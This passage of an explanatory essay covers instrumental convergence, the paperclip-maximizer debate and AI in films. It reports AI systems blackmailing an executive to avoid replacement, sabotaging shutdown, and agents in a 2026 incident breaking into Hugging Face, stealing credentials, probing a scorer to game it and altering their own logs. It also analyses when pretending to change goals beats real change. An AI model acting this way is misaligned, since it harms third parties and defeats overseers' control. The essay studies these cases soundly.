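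Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an AI taking its instructions too literally. An agent has the same reason to keep running however it got its goal, even if nobody put that goal into words. Neither Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, nor Agent-4, in *AI 2027*, got its goals by taking an order literally. Soares didn't mention orders when he explained the danger on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025. He said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

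An AI that wanted to do what people meant would also have uses for electricity and computers, but it would give them up when asked, because doing so would then be what people meant.

### Why LessWrong has squiggles

In October 2022, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the lesson people drew from the literal-order version of the paperclip story was "false and not valuable". LessWrong's encyclopedia entry was still titled "Paperclip Maximizer" in September 2020. By April 2023, the editors had renamed it *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, and it described an AI that fills the universe with tiny molecular shapes.

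The new name reflects a distinction between an outer alignment failure, in which the makers choose the wrong goal, and an inner one, in which they choose a sensible goal but training produces an AI that pursues a different one. Squiggles suit an inner failure better, because nobody would choose them as a goal.

Yudkowsky's debate with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which Loosemore recounts, shows how an AI might come to pursue such a thing. Suppose engineers train a neural network on a million pictures to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then build an AI that is designed to produce whatever the network classifies as a smile. None of the pictures shows a smiley face made of a few molecules, so the network hasn't been trained to reject one. An AI powerful enough to make such faces could fit far more of them into the galaxy than it could fit smiling people. If every object classified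 as a smile scores one point, the AI scores highest by making the kind that takes the fewest resources.

The history of the name is less clear than the new entry suggests. According to the revision history on LessWrong, the entry's editors first wrote that the inner failure was the originally intended lesson, then changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" so. They first credited the idea to Bostrom, then to conversations between the two men, and then to a message that Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list in March 2003. In the message, he described a hostile AI as pure intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, and said that this seems stupid to people only because of their own moral make-up. This is the orthogonality thesis, which is compatible with either kind of failure. Bostrom's version doesn't specify the kind of failure either.

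Some readers of the entry objected to the new name. One argued that an AI told to make paperclips and an AI that ends up wanting squiggles are now different ideas, even though they share an origin. Another said they had never seen an argument that squiggles were more likely than anything else. Since 2025, LessWrong has also had an entry by Yudkowsky under the old name, "Paperclip maximizer", which defines the agent's goal as the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each one lasts. His definition leaves out how the AI acquired the goal.

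Others have tried to replace the paperclip example. *Metric Chasing*, a story written for a contest on an online forum, follows an AI that maximizes happiness. It starts by choosing classical music to suit its owner's pulse, and ends by stimulating people's brains until they experience nothing but pleasure. Its writer wanted a more credible example to "dethrone" paperclips. A reader replied that more realistic stories sound too much like the usual ones about evil robots and tricky genies, while the oddness of paperclips makes people work out the idea for themselves. However, that oddness evidently also leads many people to misunderstand the idea.

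### Could a superintelligence be so obtuse?

Hibbard thought the smiley faces were absurd, because an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny drawing from a human face. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who taught at Wells College, made the objection general in a 2012 web essay. He argued that a machine that couldn't see the difference between making people happy and putting them on a drip would also get other subtle things wrong, such as which end of a weapon to point at its enemies. On his view, an AI is either too stupid to be dangerous or clever enough to know what people meant.

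Rob Bensinger, who wrote about AI risk, replied in 2013 that this leaves out an AI that knows what people meant and doesn't care. Loosemore's remedy was to program the AI to do what its makers mean. Bensinger pointed out that people have to write this instruction into an early version of the AI, the "seed", before it is clever enough to understand them. By the time a superintelligence could tell them how to build the seed, it would already be acting on whatever goals they had given it, and would have no reason to swap those for better ones. He also thought that developers would probably make AI intelligent before they made it kind. Intelligence is useful for nearly every goal and kindness for very few, so a seed with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to make itself more intelligent but not kinder.

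In his 2014 paper, Loosemore tried to show that the indifferent AI contradicts itself. It would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If the programmers told it that the drip plan came from a design error and it replied "I don't care", it would be treating its conclusion as certain while knowing that it could be wrong. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and predicts that an AI with this flaw would notice it and redesign itself. He also asks why an AI that has to check its plans with its programmers would rewire their brains before asking them.

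*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to the paper, argues that the AI need not be certain of anything. It would listen to the programmers, believe them, and conclude that they now regard its goal as a mistake, but it wouldn't have been programmed to want what they want. Another reader suggested "goal infallibility" as a better name for what Loosemore was attacking. An AI can be wrong about how to reach a goal or about what its makers hoped for, but it is hard to see what evidence could show it that the goal itself was wrong.

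In the later discussion, Loosemore complained that his critics had changed the subject. He was writing about an AI that sincerely wants to make people happy, and whose goal includes checking with its programmers. That is a fair objection to the stories he quotes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, had described a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" that might still rewire people to be happiest sitting in jars. If the design really had succeeded, the machine would not do that. But Bensinger's side described a more likely accident, in which the AI never had the goal its makers intended. Loosemore showed that a capable AI would probably not misread its instructions for long, but this does little to rule out the other two explanations for the dead fish.

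Bensinger and Loosemore were both partly wrong about how AI would develop. Bensinger expected that people would have to solve the problem of meaning before they could build an AI that followed the intent of an instruction, but language models learned to follow intent fairly well from huge amounts of text. Loosemore expected the dangerous designs, in which goals are explicit statements like lines in a program, to lose out to systems that weigh many soft considerations at once. He noted that the world's people, about seven billion of them, were already systems of this second kind. Today's neural networks are much closer to his description, but nobody can simply read off such a network's goals, which makes it harder to check that they are the ones its makers intended.

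### Five modest goals

Loosemore thought that weighing many considerations would keep an AI from going to extremes. Weighing them does make an AI less reckless, but the AI still has a reason to gather resources.

Suppose that an agent has R units of resources and five projects: a garden, a library, a telescope, a proof and a collection of clocks. Each is worth the square root of what the agent spends on it, so four times the spending only doubles the value. With returns that fall off in this way, the agent does best by dividing its resources equally. Each project gets R/5, and the total value is

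5 × √(R/5) = √(5R)

If R doubles, the total rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. This agent looks little like the one in the paperclip story, because it has varied interests and gains less from each addition to a project as the project grows. But it is still technically a maximizer, because no total is enough for it and it always has a use for more resources.

The falling returns matter when taking more is risky. Suppose that people own as much as the agent does, and that it could try to seize their share but would lose everything if it failed. Success would double what the agent has, but the agent would value the total only 1.41 times as much, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1/1.41, or 71%. A paperclip maker that values every clip equally would value the doubled total twice as much, so it would try if its chance of success were above 50%.

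The agent might also care about people. We can treat their welfare as a sixth project, worth w times the square root of what it gets. The best division then gives people a share of

w² / (5 + w²)

If the agent cares about people a tenth as much as about its clocks, w is 0.1 and the share is 0.2%. Even 0.2% of the sun's output is more than four million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An agent whose returns didn't diminish would give people nothing, because it would always gain more by spending the next unit on something it valued more.

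So a very small concern for people could be enough, if the AI cared about something they would recognize as their welfare. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI is unlikely to have even that much concern, and that it wouldn't keep people for their usefulness either, because they are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If w is zero, the share is zero too. Much of the disagreement about whether people would survive a takeover is about whether w would be zero or just small, and the square-root calculation can't determine that.

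### A hundred clips and a recount

Some goals can be completed. Imagine an AI that wants 100 paperclips to exist and doesn't care about having more. Success is worth 1 to it and failure 0. It makes the clips and counts them, and there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted and the pile is short. Suppose that each recount, with any shortfall made up, removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first recount then adds 0.009 to the AI's expected value, the second adds 0.0009, and the nth adds

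0.009 × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of a miscount gets very small but never reaches zero. If a recount uses up nothing the AI cares about, another one is always worth doing, and so is building a better counting machine. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips reasons this way. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025) retells the example with a million clips and an AI that turns the whole solar system into equipment for counting them.

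Now suppose each recount carries a penalty of one millionth of the value of success. The fourth recount adds nine millionths, so the AI does it, but the fifth would add only 0.9 millionths, so the AI stops after four. Even if the penalty were a million times smaller, the AI would stop after ten. A tiny penalty on effort is therefore enough to end the recounting before it consumes the solar system, so the endless recount is one of the more fragile scenarios in the paperclip literature.

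But the drawbacks of recounting restrain an AI only if it cares about them. Using up the town's electricity won't hold it back if it doesn't care about the town. An AI that dislikes only its own effort could avoid that effort by writing a short program that counts for ever. The wording of the goal also matters. An AI that has to deliver 100 clips by noon has nothing left to protect after noon, while one that wants the clips to exist for ever has to guard them. But until the hundredth clip is finished, even the AI with the noon deadline has a reason to avoid being switched off.

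Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that if an AI has picked up an unintended goal like these, and the goal takes little to satisfy, its developers should consider satisfying it. This applies only if they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously and if satisfying the goal wouldn't make the AI much less useful or risk making it more ambitious. Refusing would needlessly give the AI a reason to work against them. The approach would suit the AI that wants 100 clips better than the one with five projects, which would still want more after receiving what its developers offered.

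### Chatbots that get the point

A person who asks a current chatbot for help getting some paperclips will probably get a link to a shop. Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, think this counts against the classic arguments and seems to refute the worry about instrumental convergence. Language models learn by imitating human text, so their goals tend to resemble human goals, and they have become excellent reasoners without becoming maximizers. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine one "neurotically counting and recounting" the paperclips it has fetched.

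Today's models usually understand what people mean, which refutes the story of an AI that takes its order literally. Instrumental convergence survives this objection because an agent with several projects, and no urge to keep rechecking its work, can still have reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Defenders of the classic arguments usually answer that they never doubted an AI would understand people, only that it would care. Critics can reply that today's models also do what the user intended most of the time, which is the best evidence anyone could expect so far that they care, or at least act as if they do.

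When the host of Clearer Thinking put this to Soares, he answered with a comparison to human evolution from his book with Yudkowsky. Natural selection favored ancestors who had many children, and for a long time their desires led them to do so. Then people invented contraception, which let them satisfy some of those desires without having children. Similarly, an AI may be helpful because that satisfies other desires in its present situation, and with more power it could satisfy them in other ways. The comparison explains how an AI's good behavior could mislead us, but it would apply however well the AI behaved, so we can't use it to judge how likely we are to be misled.

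Raghavan and Schneier deny that the models understand people so well. They write that AI does not yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible, and cite an agent that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant. This would be useful, but it would not explain the departure. If we asked almost any current model whether a gym member would want it to cancel strangers' bookings, it would probably say no. In that case the agent understood the request, but something in its training had made it give the booking more weight than the strangers, and clearer instructions would only partly help.

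Salib and Goldstein's own essay gives the most persuasive reply. After training a model by imitation, developers now reward it for long chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies no person had taught it. Salib and Goldstein warn that models trained this way may "swerve back" towards the strange behavior the classic arguments predicted.

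How far AIs go in seeking resources and avoiding interruption may depend on how they choose their actions. A programming agent might search for the action most likely to get the software finished. That search would favor getting more computers and fewer interruptions, even if the agent had no earlier goal of getting either. Or the agent might do what a good programmer would do at each step, out of habit from training, without searching this way. Training by imitation encourages the habit, while rewards that depend only on the final result encourage the search for whatever works, particularly on long tasks where habit is not enough.

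Salib and Goldstein also argue that AIs with human-like goals could be dangerous because they resemble us. People aren't maximizers and they understand one another well, but they still fight wars over scarce resources. Salib and Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to own property, make contracts and bring some kinds of lawsuits, so that they have more to gain from trade. In the example with five projects, suppose peaceful trade increased the agent's resources by a quarter. Its total would rise by about 12% without a fight, and it would need a 79% chance of winning, instead of 71%, before seizing people's share became the better choice.

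## What other false impressions do the stories leave?

In late 2017, Chris Noessel, a designer who blogs about the technology in science fiction, ran a workshop on which stories about AI people should be telling but aren't. He continued the work alone and published the results as a series of posts, *Untold AI* (2018). The series is probably the most systematic comparison so far between AI on screen and the concerns of AI researchers, and it covers much more than AI that takes orders literally, like a genie.

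### Films against manifestos

Noessel collected about 120 films, series and single episodes, from Metropolis (1927) to 2017 releases. For each, he asked what a viewer could reasonably conclude about AI in general, and called each conclusion a "takeaway". Demon Seed, whose computer is wicked throughout, got "AI will be evil". A title could have several takeaways, and he ended up with 35.

He also read nine documents in which researchers and institutes recommend how to develop AI, including Bostrom's book Superintelligence. He condensed them into about 50 recommendations and looked for takeaways related to each. For example, he linked "AI will seek to subjugate us" to the recommendation that an AI's goals should agree with ours. He found a match on screen for 22 recommendations and none for 27. The unmatched ones included recommendations that AI should explain its reasoning, that people should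 be able to appeal against its decisions, and that researchers should work with legislators. A later version drew on two more documents, one of which Noessel had helped to write, and raised the number without a match to 29.

Some takeaways matched no recommendation, and *Untold AI* calls these "pure fiction". Noessel says there are 12 but lists 11. They include AI that is evil from the start, AI that suddenly becomes conscious, AI that wants to be human, and AI that learns to value life.

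The comparison mentions instrumental convergence only in parentheses, in a recommendation to watch for malicious AI "(and instrumental convergence)". Noessel counts that recommendation among those that do appear on screen, but none of the 35 takeaways is the idea itself. Its parts appear separately in the list, which is ordered by frequency. AI that violently defends itself comes 16th, AI that resists changes to its goals 25th, AI that copies itself 27th, and AI that gains influence through money 31st. Noessel classes AI that copies itself as pure fiction because copies of a beneficial AI would do no harm. That seems a mistake, because an AI with almost any goal could use copies to stay in operation. A viewer could see all these parts in different films without learning that the same few steps would serve very different goals.

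The main exception is Person of Interest (2011–2016), a television series about two rival surveillance AIs. Noessel credits it with illustrating instrumental convergence and ranks it first for agreement with the science. Each title gained a point for every takeaway that matched a recommendation and lost five for every myth. He multiplied the total by the title's critics' rating on Rotten Tomatoes, so a well-reviewed title could outrank a more accurate one with poor reviews. The Terminator came eighth, although he elsewhere describes its AI as simply evil.

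Noessel calls his tagging "much more of a craft than a science". Nobody else tagged the titles independently, so we don't know how much another viewer would agree. Some of the matching is puzzling. The recommendation to build AIs that balance one another has no match, even though one takeaway is that several AIs will keep one another in balance. The weighting is also uneven, since all of Star Trek: The Next Generation counts as one title while the Terminator and Transformers films count as five each. The list leaves out games and books, and it ends before most people had used a large language model. It is useful for seeing which ideas recur on screen, but not for estimating their exact proportions.

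### Waking up and turning evil

The tenth most common takeaway, found in 12 titles, is that machines can suddenly become conscious. In Electric Dreams (1984), a home computer comes to life after its owner pours champagne on it, and in Short Circuit (1986), lightning brings a military robot to life. Skynet turns against people soon after becoming self-aware.

Instrumental convergence doesn't require consciousness. The agent only has to predict the results of its actions, including the result of being switched off, and choose between them. Skynet's choice of whether to fight depended on its chances of survival and the value of its goal, not on feelings. A conscious AI might also fear death, giving it another reason to resist, and consciousness would matter greatly to how people ought to treat it. But a viewer who is waiting for the machine to become conscious may think that an unconscious one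 is safe.

Film AIs often have less hateful motives than people remember, though many are hateful. "AI will be evil" is the seventh most common takeaway, while "humans will be immaterial to AI", which is much closer to the theory of instrumental convergence, is 15th. The gentlest version of that second idea is Her (2013), in which the AIs outgrow people and leave. Noessel thinks an AI that had stopped caring about people would be more likely to treat them as raw material than to leave. That follows if the AI can use what is on Earth and loses little by taking it.

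In other films, the villain is a person who uses AI. "Evil will use AI for evil" is second on the list, behind "AI will be useful servants". According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), Bostrom thinks popular culture has led us to picture a hostile organization programming software to conquer the world. People may well misuse AI in this way, but a film about such misuse can't explain why an AI with well-meaning makers might also be dangerous.

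### Do they need bodies?

Most screen AIs are robots, though *Untold AI* gives two figures for how many. One post has robots in 84% of titles, AIs without a mobile body in 42%, and both in 16%. Those figures can't all be right, because

84% + 42% − 16% = 110%

A later post gives a figure of 74% for robots, which brings the total to 100%. If that figure is correct, 58% of the titles have only robots and 26% have only AIs without bodies. Cost may be one reason robots are more common, since Noessel suggests that having a character say an actor is a robot is cheaper than using special effects.

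In the theory, a body is one more resource, useful for some plans and unnecessary for others. An AI with a bank account can pay people to move things for it, and one that controls a factory already has machinery. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technology, calls it a myth that robots are the main concern. *Untold AI* reports the institute's further point that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.

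An AI that got rid of people would first need machines to take over their physical work, such as repairing power stations. But there would be little reason to make these machines look like us. And a film that starts when they march into the city has skipped the period when people could most easily have stopped them.

### Open war between equals

A war that either side could win usually means the AI made Clippy's mistake of moving too early. AI safety researchers call the alternative a "treacherous turn", in which an AI pretends to care about people until it is powerful enough to stop them from switching it off. The AI in Universal Paperclips makes such a turn when it releases the drones.

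An AI might still start an even fight if it expected its makers to replace it next month, or a rival to overtake it, because it might prefer a 50% chance of winning now to a smaller chance later. So the films' wars make more sense for an AI of moderate ability with a deadline than for a superintelligence, which the AIs in these films are often supposed to be.

Film AIs also tend to act alone or as a single bloc. Instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect AIs to unite. If one AI wants computers to make paperclips and another wants them to make thumbtacks, the two are competitors as much as allies. Their competition wouldn't necessarily protect people, since they could avoid a war by dividing the planet between themselves. An AI might also have human partners, such as a company that profits from it or a government that fears its rivals' AI more than its own.

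### Paradoxes and plugs

In the Star Trek episode "I, Mudd" (1967), Captain Kirk tells an android that everything Harry Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then tells it that he is lying, and the android breaks down trying to work this out. A well-designed program would limit the time it spent on any one question and then return to its task. The argument for instrumental convergence doesn't require an agent to settle the truth of every sentence it hears.

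Another kind of argument could work. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers what you could say to a paperclip maximizer that was about to turn you into clips. You could point out a mistake in its calculations, if it had made one. Otherwise you would need to show that sparing you would lead to more paperclips. *WarGames* (1983) ends in roughly this way. A military computer plays through every version of a nuclear war, finds that nobody can win, and stops. It stops because it has learned that war will not achieve its goal, not because anyone has confused it or taught it to love people. This makes the ending more plausible than it looks.

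In 2001: A Space Odyssey, Bowman shuts HAL down by disconnecting its memory piece by piece. He succeeds because HAL exists in one place and fails to keep him out of the ship. An AI that foresaw the attempt would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere, make itself indispensable, or give nobody cause to shut it down. People still have a good chance of shutting it down if they act before it has done any of these. Viewers would be equally wrong to conclude from HAL that shutdown will always work or from Colossus that it never does.

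### Goals that change for a reason

On screen, an AI tends either to keep its goal until somebody destroys the AI or to change its goal because it grows fond of people. Noessel calls the second plot, used in Chappie (2015), the worst of the pure fictions because it suggests that people are so lovable that any machine will eventually care about them. Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to keep its goals seems to support the first plot.

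Miller and colleagues describe a large exception, which Omohundro had mentioned more briefly. Their paper opens with a story about an AI that cares only about paperclips and has just reached human intelligence. Its programmers worry that it will turn them into clips, and ask what it can do to reassure them. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break its word once it no longer feared the off switch. So it rewrites its own goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. Later it makes its code easier to read so that they can check, and it no longer wants to overpower everyone by the time it can.

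Such a change usually requires three things. The AI must expect the change to bring about more of what it wants now, the AI must depend on how others treat it, and those others must be able to see its goal at least partly. If they couldn't, the AI could keep its old goal and act as if the goal had changed.

Suppose that the AI has a 30% chance of staying on if it openly keeps its goal. If it really changes, it has a 90% chance but will spend only half its resources on clips. If N is the number of clips it could make with everything it has, it can expect

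0.3 × N = 0.3N clips if it keeps its goal

0.9 × 0.5N = 0.45N clips if it changes

so it should change. But a successful pretense would bring the full N. If the programmers switch it off whenever they catch it pretending, then pretending is better still once its chance of getting away with it is above 45%. Larger concessions make pretending more tempting. If the programmers insisted that only 40% of its resources go to clips, a chance above 36% would be enough.

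The argument is therefore reassuring only while people can inspect an AI's goals better than the AI can disguise them. The AI in the story considers pretending and decides that its programmers would probably catch it, but a cleverer AI might go undetected. Miller and colleagues say their analysis does not weaken the case for AI risk. They also expect an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent to keep its goal, because it could ignore what others thought of it.

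Repeated bargains could take an AI a long way from where it began. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose that a war would leave them with 10 billion of each product, while joining would mean 30 billion thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared goal, the two outcomes are worth

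war: ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10

joining: ½ × 0 + ½ × 30 = 15

so both agree, and the former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips. Each change was reasonable by the goal it had at the time. It could have protected itself by refusing in advance any later change that its original goal would count as a loss, but then its first ally would have had less reason to trust it.

Miller and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that if many evenly matched AIs competed and falling slightly behind meant death, the survivors might end up with nearly the same goal. An AI that still cared much about paperclips would lose to one that cared instead about winning allies and deterring enemies. This would not happen if the AIs could agree to limit the competition. If it did happen, the orthogonality thesis would have to be qualified to say that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in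 some environment, but not in every environment.

None of this resembles the change of heart in the films or what happens to the Drifters in Universal Paperclips, which lose their goal without choosing to.

### Why drama favors these choices

*Untold AI* calls AI an "easy" villain because audiences can hate it without the film condemning any country or ideology. Noessel finds superintelligence "really hard to write for", since something that can outthink the heroes at every step leaves them nothing to do. Filmmakers get around this by making it less clever than they claim, as with Skynet, or by giving it the weaknesses of a new machine. An AI of roughly human intelligence is easier to write, because it is a person with one or two differences. Films usually leave out the work of developing AI because it is slow and repetitive. A plot about monitoring an AI has to explain both the AI and the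 monitor before anything can happen.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave the name "good-story bias" to the way our sense of what is plausible favors whatever would make a good story. A disaster that killed everyone suddenly and without warning would be a dull film, so we may think it less likely than it is. A calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that one in ten of the ways an AI could take over involves an open, even fight, and that studios film 60% of the scripts with such a fight and 5% of the others. The share of films with a fight would then be

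(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

These figures are invented, but they show that films could be badly unrepresentative even if every scriptwriter understood the subject perfectly.

### The missing stories

Some scholars object more to how much attention the usual stories get than to their errors. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in computing, the social sciences and the humanities in the summer of 2020. One spoke of a "story crisis". The interviewees thought that the familiar stories present AI as either a threat or the answer to everything, and they mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film. Several noticed that the people who design and run the machines hardly appear in these films, which makes it harder to ask who is responsible.

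The experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed wanted more stories about AI on farms, in supply chains and in hospitals, about AI and the arts, and about people harmed by biased systems. One admitted that many of these would be "boring stories". Another predicted that the future would look more like Google than The Terminator. Chubb and colleagues blame the shortage partly on money, because sensational stories attract more attention and advertising.

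The study recorded what these academics believed about public storytelling and did not measure the stories themselves. Some of their technical judgments now look wrong. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one doubted that even human-level AI was a realistic prospect. Their complaint about balance doesn't depend on those forecasts, but addressing it wouldn't correct the false impressions. A film about AI in a warehouse could be accurate and useful without showing why an AI might resist being switched off.

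One interviewee suggested testing a story by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether it still makes sense. The test rules out stories about AI that hates people, because payroll software that despises the staff sounds absurd. But payroll software that hides its plans to avoid being shut down sounds just as absurd, so the test would also rule out one of the few things the films get right. A capable enough agent could have a good reason to hide its plans.

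Defenders of the films think the errors matter less than the basic worry about power and goals, which the films do convey. In skluug's view, a summary of the danger doesn't even have to explain instrumental convergence. Yglesias adds in Slow Boring that people enjoy watching and discussing these films, so writers can use them to introduce the subject. The defenders seem right about persuading someone that the subject deserves attention, but the films are less helpful for judging a particular AI. A polite program with no body and no sign of feelings looks nothing like the Terminator but could still have a reason to hide its goals.

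The comparison may also work better with some audiences than others. A reader of skluug's essay argued, while admitting it was only an intuition, that engineers and policy staff tend to prefer practical and realistic arguments and are more likely to listen to someone who says the danger is not like The Terminator.

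## Have real AI agents behaved like the ones in the stories?

By late 2026, AI agents had done several things that resembled scenes from films. In tests, they had blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them and sabotaged their own shutdown. Outside any test scenario, hundreds of them had broken into another company's computers, and two had weakened the software that was monitoring them. Whether these cases illustrate instrumental convergence depends on why the agents acted this way, and the evidence for that is much better in some cases than in others.

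### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

The best-known test comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the scenario. Claude Opus 4 monitors the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge, where an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut the model down. When it learns from the emails that Johnson is having an affair, it threatens to expose him.

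In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on 16 models from several companies. In the main version, Johnson's plans for the company also conflicted with the goal the model had been given. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. The models almost never chose blackmail when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement.

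This looks like HAL's reasoning, and it seems to pass the goal-replacement test, since a model that wanted to prove theorems couldn't do so after a shutdown either. But another result is evidence against this reading. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 describes a version in which the emails said the replacement would be more capable and share the model's values. An agent that cared only about its goal should welcome such a successor, but Claude Opus 4 still chose blackmail in 84% of runs. It may not have believed the emails. Otherwise, it was either treating survival as something like a final goal or playing the part of a threatened AI.

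Critics rightly objected that the set-up was contrived. The designers put emails about the affair and the shutdown in the same inbox, and a reader who found those two facts together early in a novel would expect blackmail. They had also closed off the milder options. Anthropic reported that when the model had more choices, it preferred to send pleading emails to the people in charge.

Models can also notice that a scenario is a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 55% of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. That makes it harder to argue that the model was knowingly acting out a story, because a model playing a role would have no reason to stop when it recognized the scenario as fiction. But it also means that good behavior in a test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. The experiment shows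 that models would resort to blackmail under enough pressure, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so in actual use.

### An unfinished set of problems

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI, tested a more ordinary scenario. Partway through a set of simple math problems, a model received a notice that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs. In a paper that September, Palisade reported that some newer models also interfered despite such instructions, in one case 97% of the time.

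Here too, the objection was that the models might have misunderstood. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test in July 2025 and read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seemed to treat finishing the problems as its main duty. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, neither Gemini nor o3 resisted. When there was no task left to finish, the models always shut down on request.

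Rajamanoharan and Nanda offered this as a more prosaic explanation than self-preservation, but it is also close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described. The models stayed on because they had something left to do, and they stopped resisting when they had nothing left to do or when stopping became part of the task. Arbital's traveller buys a plane ticket for the same kind of reason. The less dramatic test is therefore the better example of an instrumental goal.

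### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

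The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and a large number of credentials. Over the following week, agents also gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI noticed on July 19.

Their motives were much narrower than their methods. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company explains that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore

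(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved before. Part of the difference is probably that agents with easier tasks finished and left. The rest suggests that agents looked for outside help when they couldn't succeed without it.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answers by cheating. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, so they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its count, 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 to get shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents had got their answers,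 so they could have handed them in on the first day, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The attack passes the goal-replacement test fairly well. An agent stuck on an impossible theorem and expecting a strict examiner would have had the same uses for information about the examiner, other agents' notes and more computers. OpenAI similarly describes some agents as seeking capabilities "instrumentally useful to the collective". As far as anyone can tell, each agent also had a small goal, to pass one test, which is closer to Bostrom's 32 paperclips than to a universe full of them. Even a small goal can lead to large steps if the agent has no ordinary way to reach it.

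### "Peers doing it"

Some features of the attack resemble *AI 2027*. The agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and left notes for successors, and one passed its research to another that had more time left. Many risked their own tasks, or ended their own runs, so that the others could learn something. One hesitated because it had a very large remaining budget, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's copies also don't mind being switched off, as long as the collective goes on.

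Survival has little instrumental value for an agent that can no longer pass its own test, so giving up survival is consistent with the theory. Helping strangers is harder to explain by the goal of passing one's own test. METR found that the agents often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks and rarely asked for anything in return. OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams, and it thinks the habit of communicating spread from that training to agents that were supposed to work alone.

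Nobody has reported an agent expressing hatred of people. The agents expressed excitement about finding one another, and sometimes doubts about what they were doing. A few refused to take part. Others, who were using stolen credentials at the time, considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but gave up the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulating a real person. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but went ahead anyway. Its reasons were that the task was impossible and "peers doing it", a more ordinary excuse than any film AI in the earlier comparison has.

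The agents were also less secretive towards people than a Sable or a Clippy would be. At least a fifth of them showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to do so in small trials, but the reasoning METR saw was about fooling the scorer. The agents seldom thought about hiding from humans, and METR found only three to six that considered alerting someone and none that actually did so.

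The agents also did not keep what they had taken. A large share of the runs ended together on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked the credentials and informed the police. Some of the remaining agents assumed the loss of access was a technical fault and decided to wait until the service recovered, whereas Skynet would have treated it as an attack.

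METR's findings are limited evidence about the agents' motives. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on another OpenAI model to read most of them, and they did not have time to check how it had sorted the agents' reasons. The agents' written reasoning may also leave out some of their motives.

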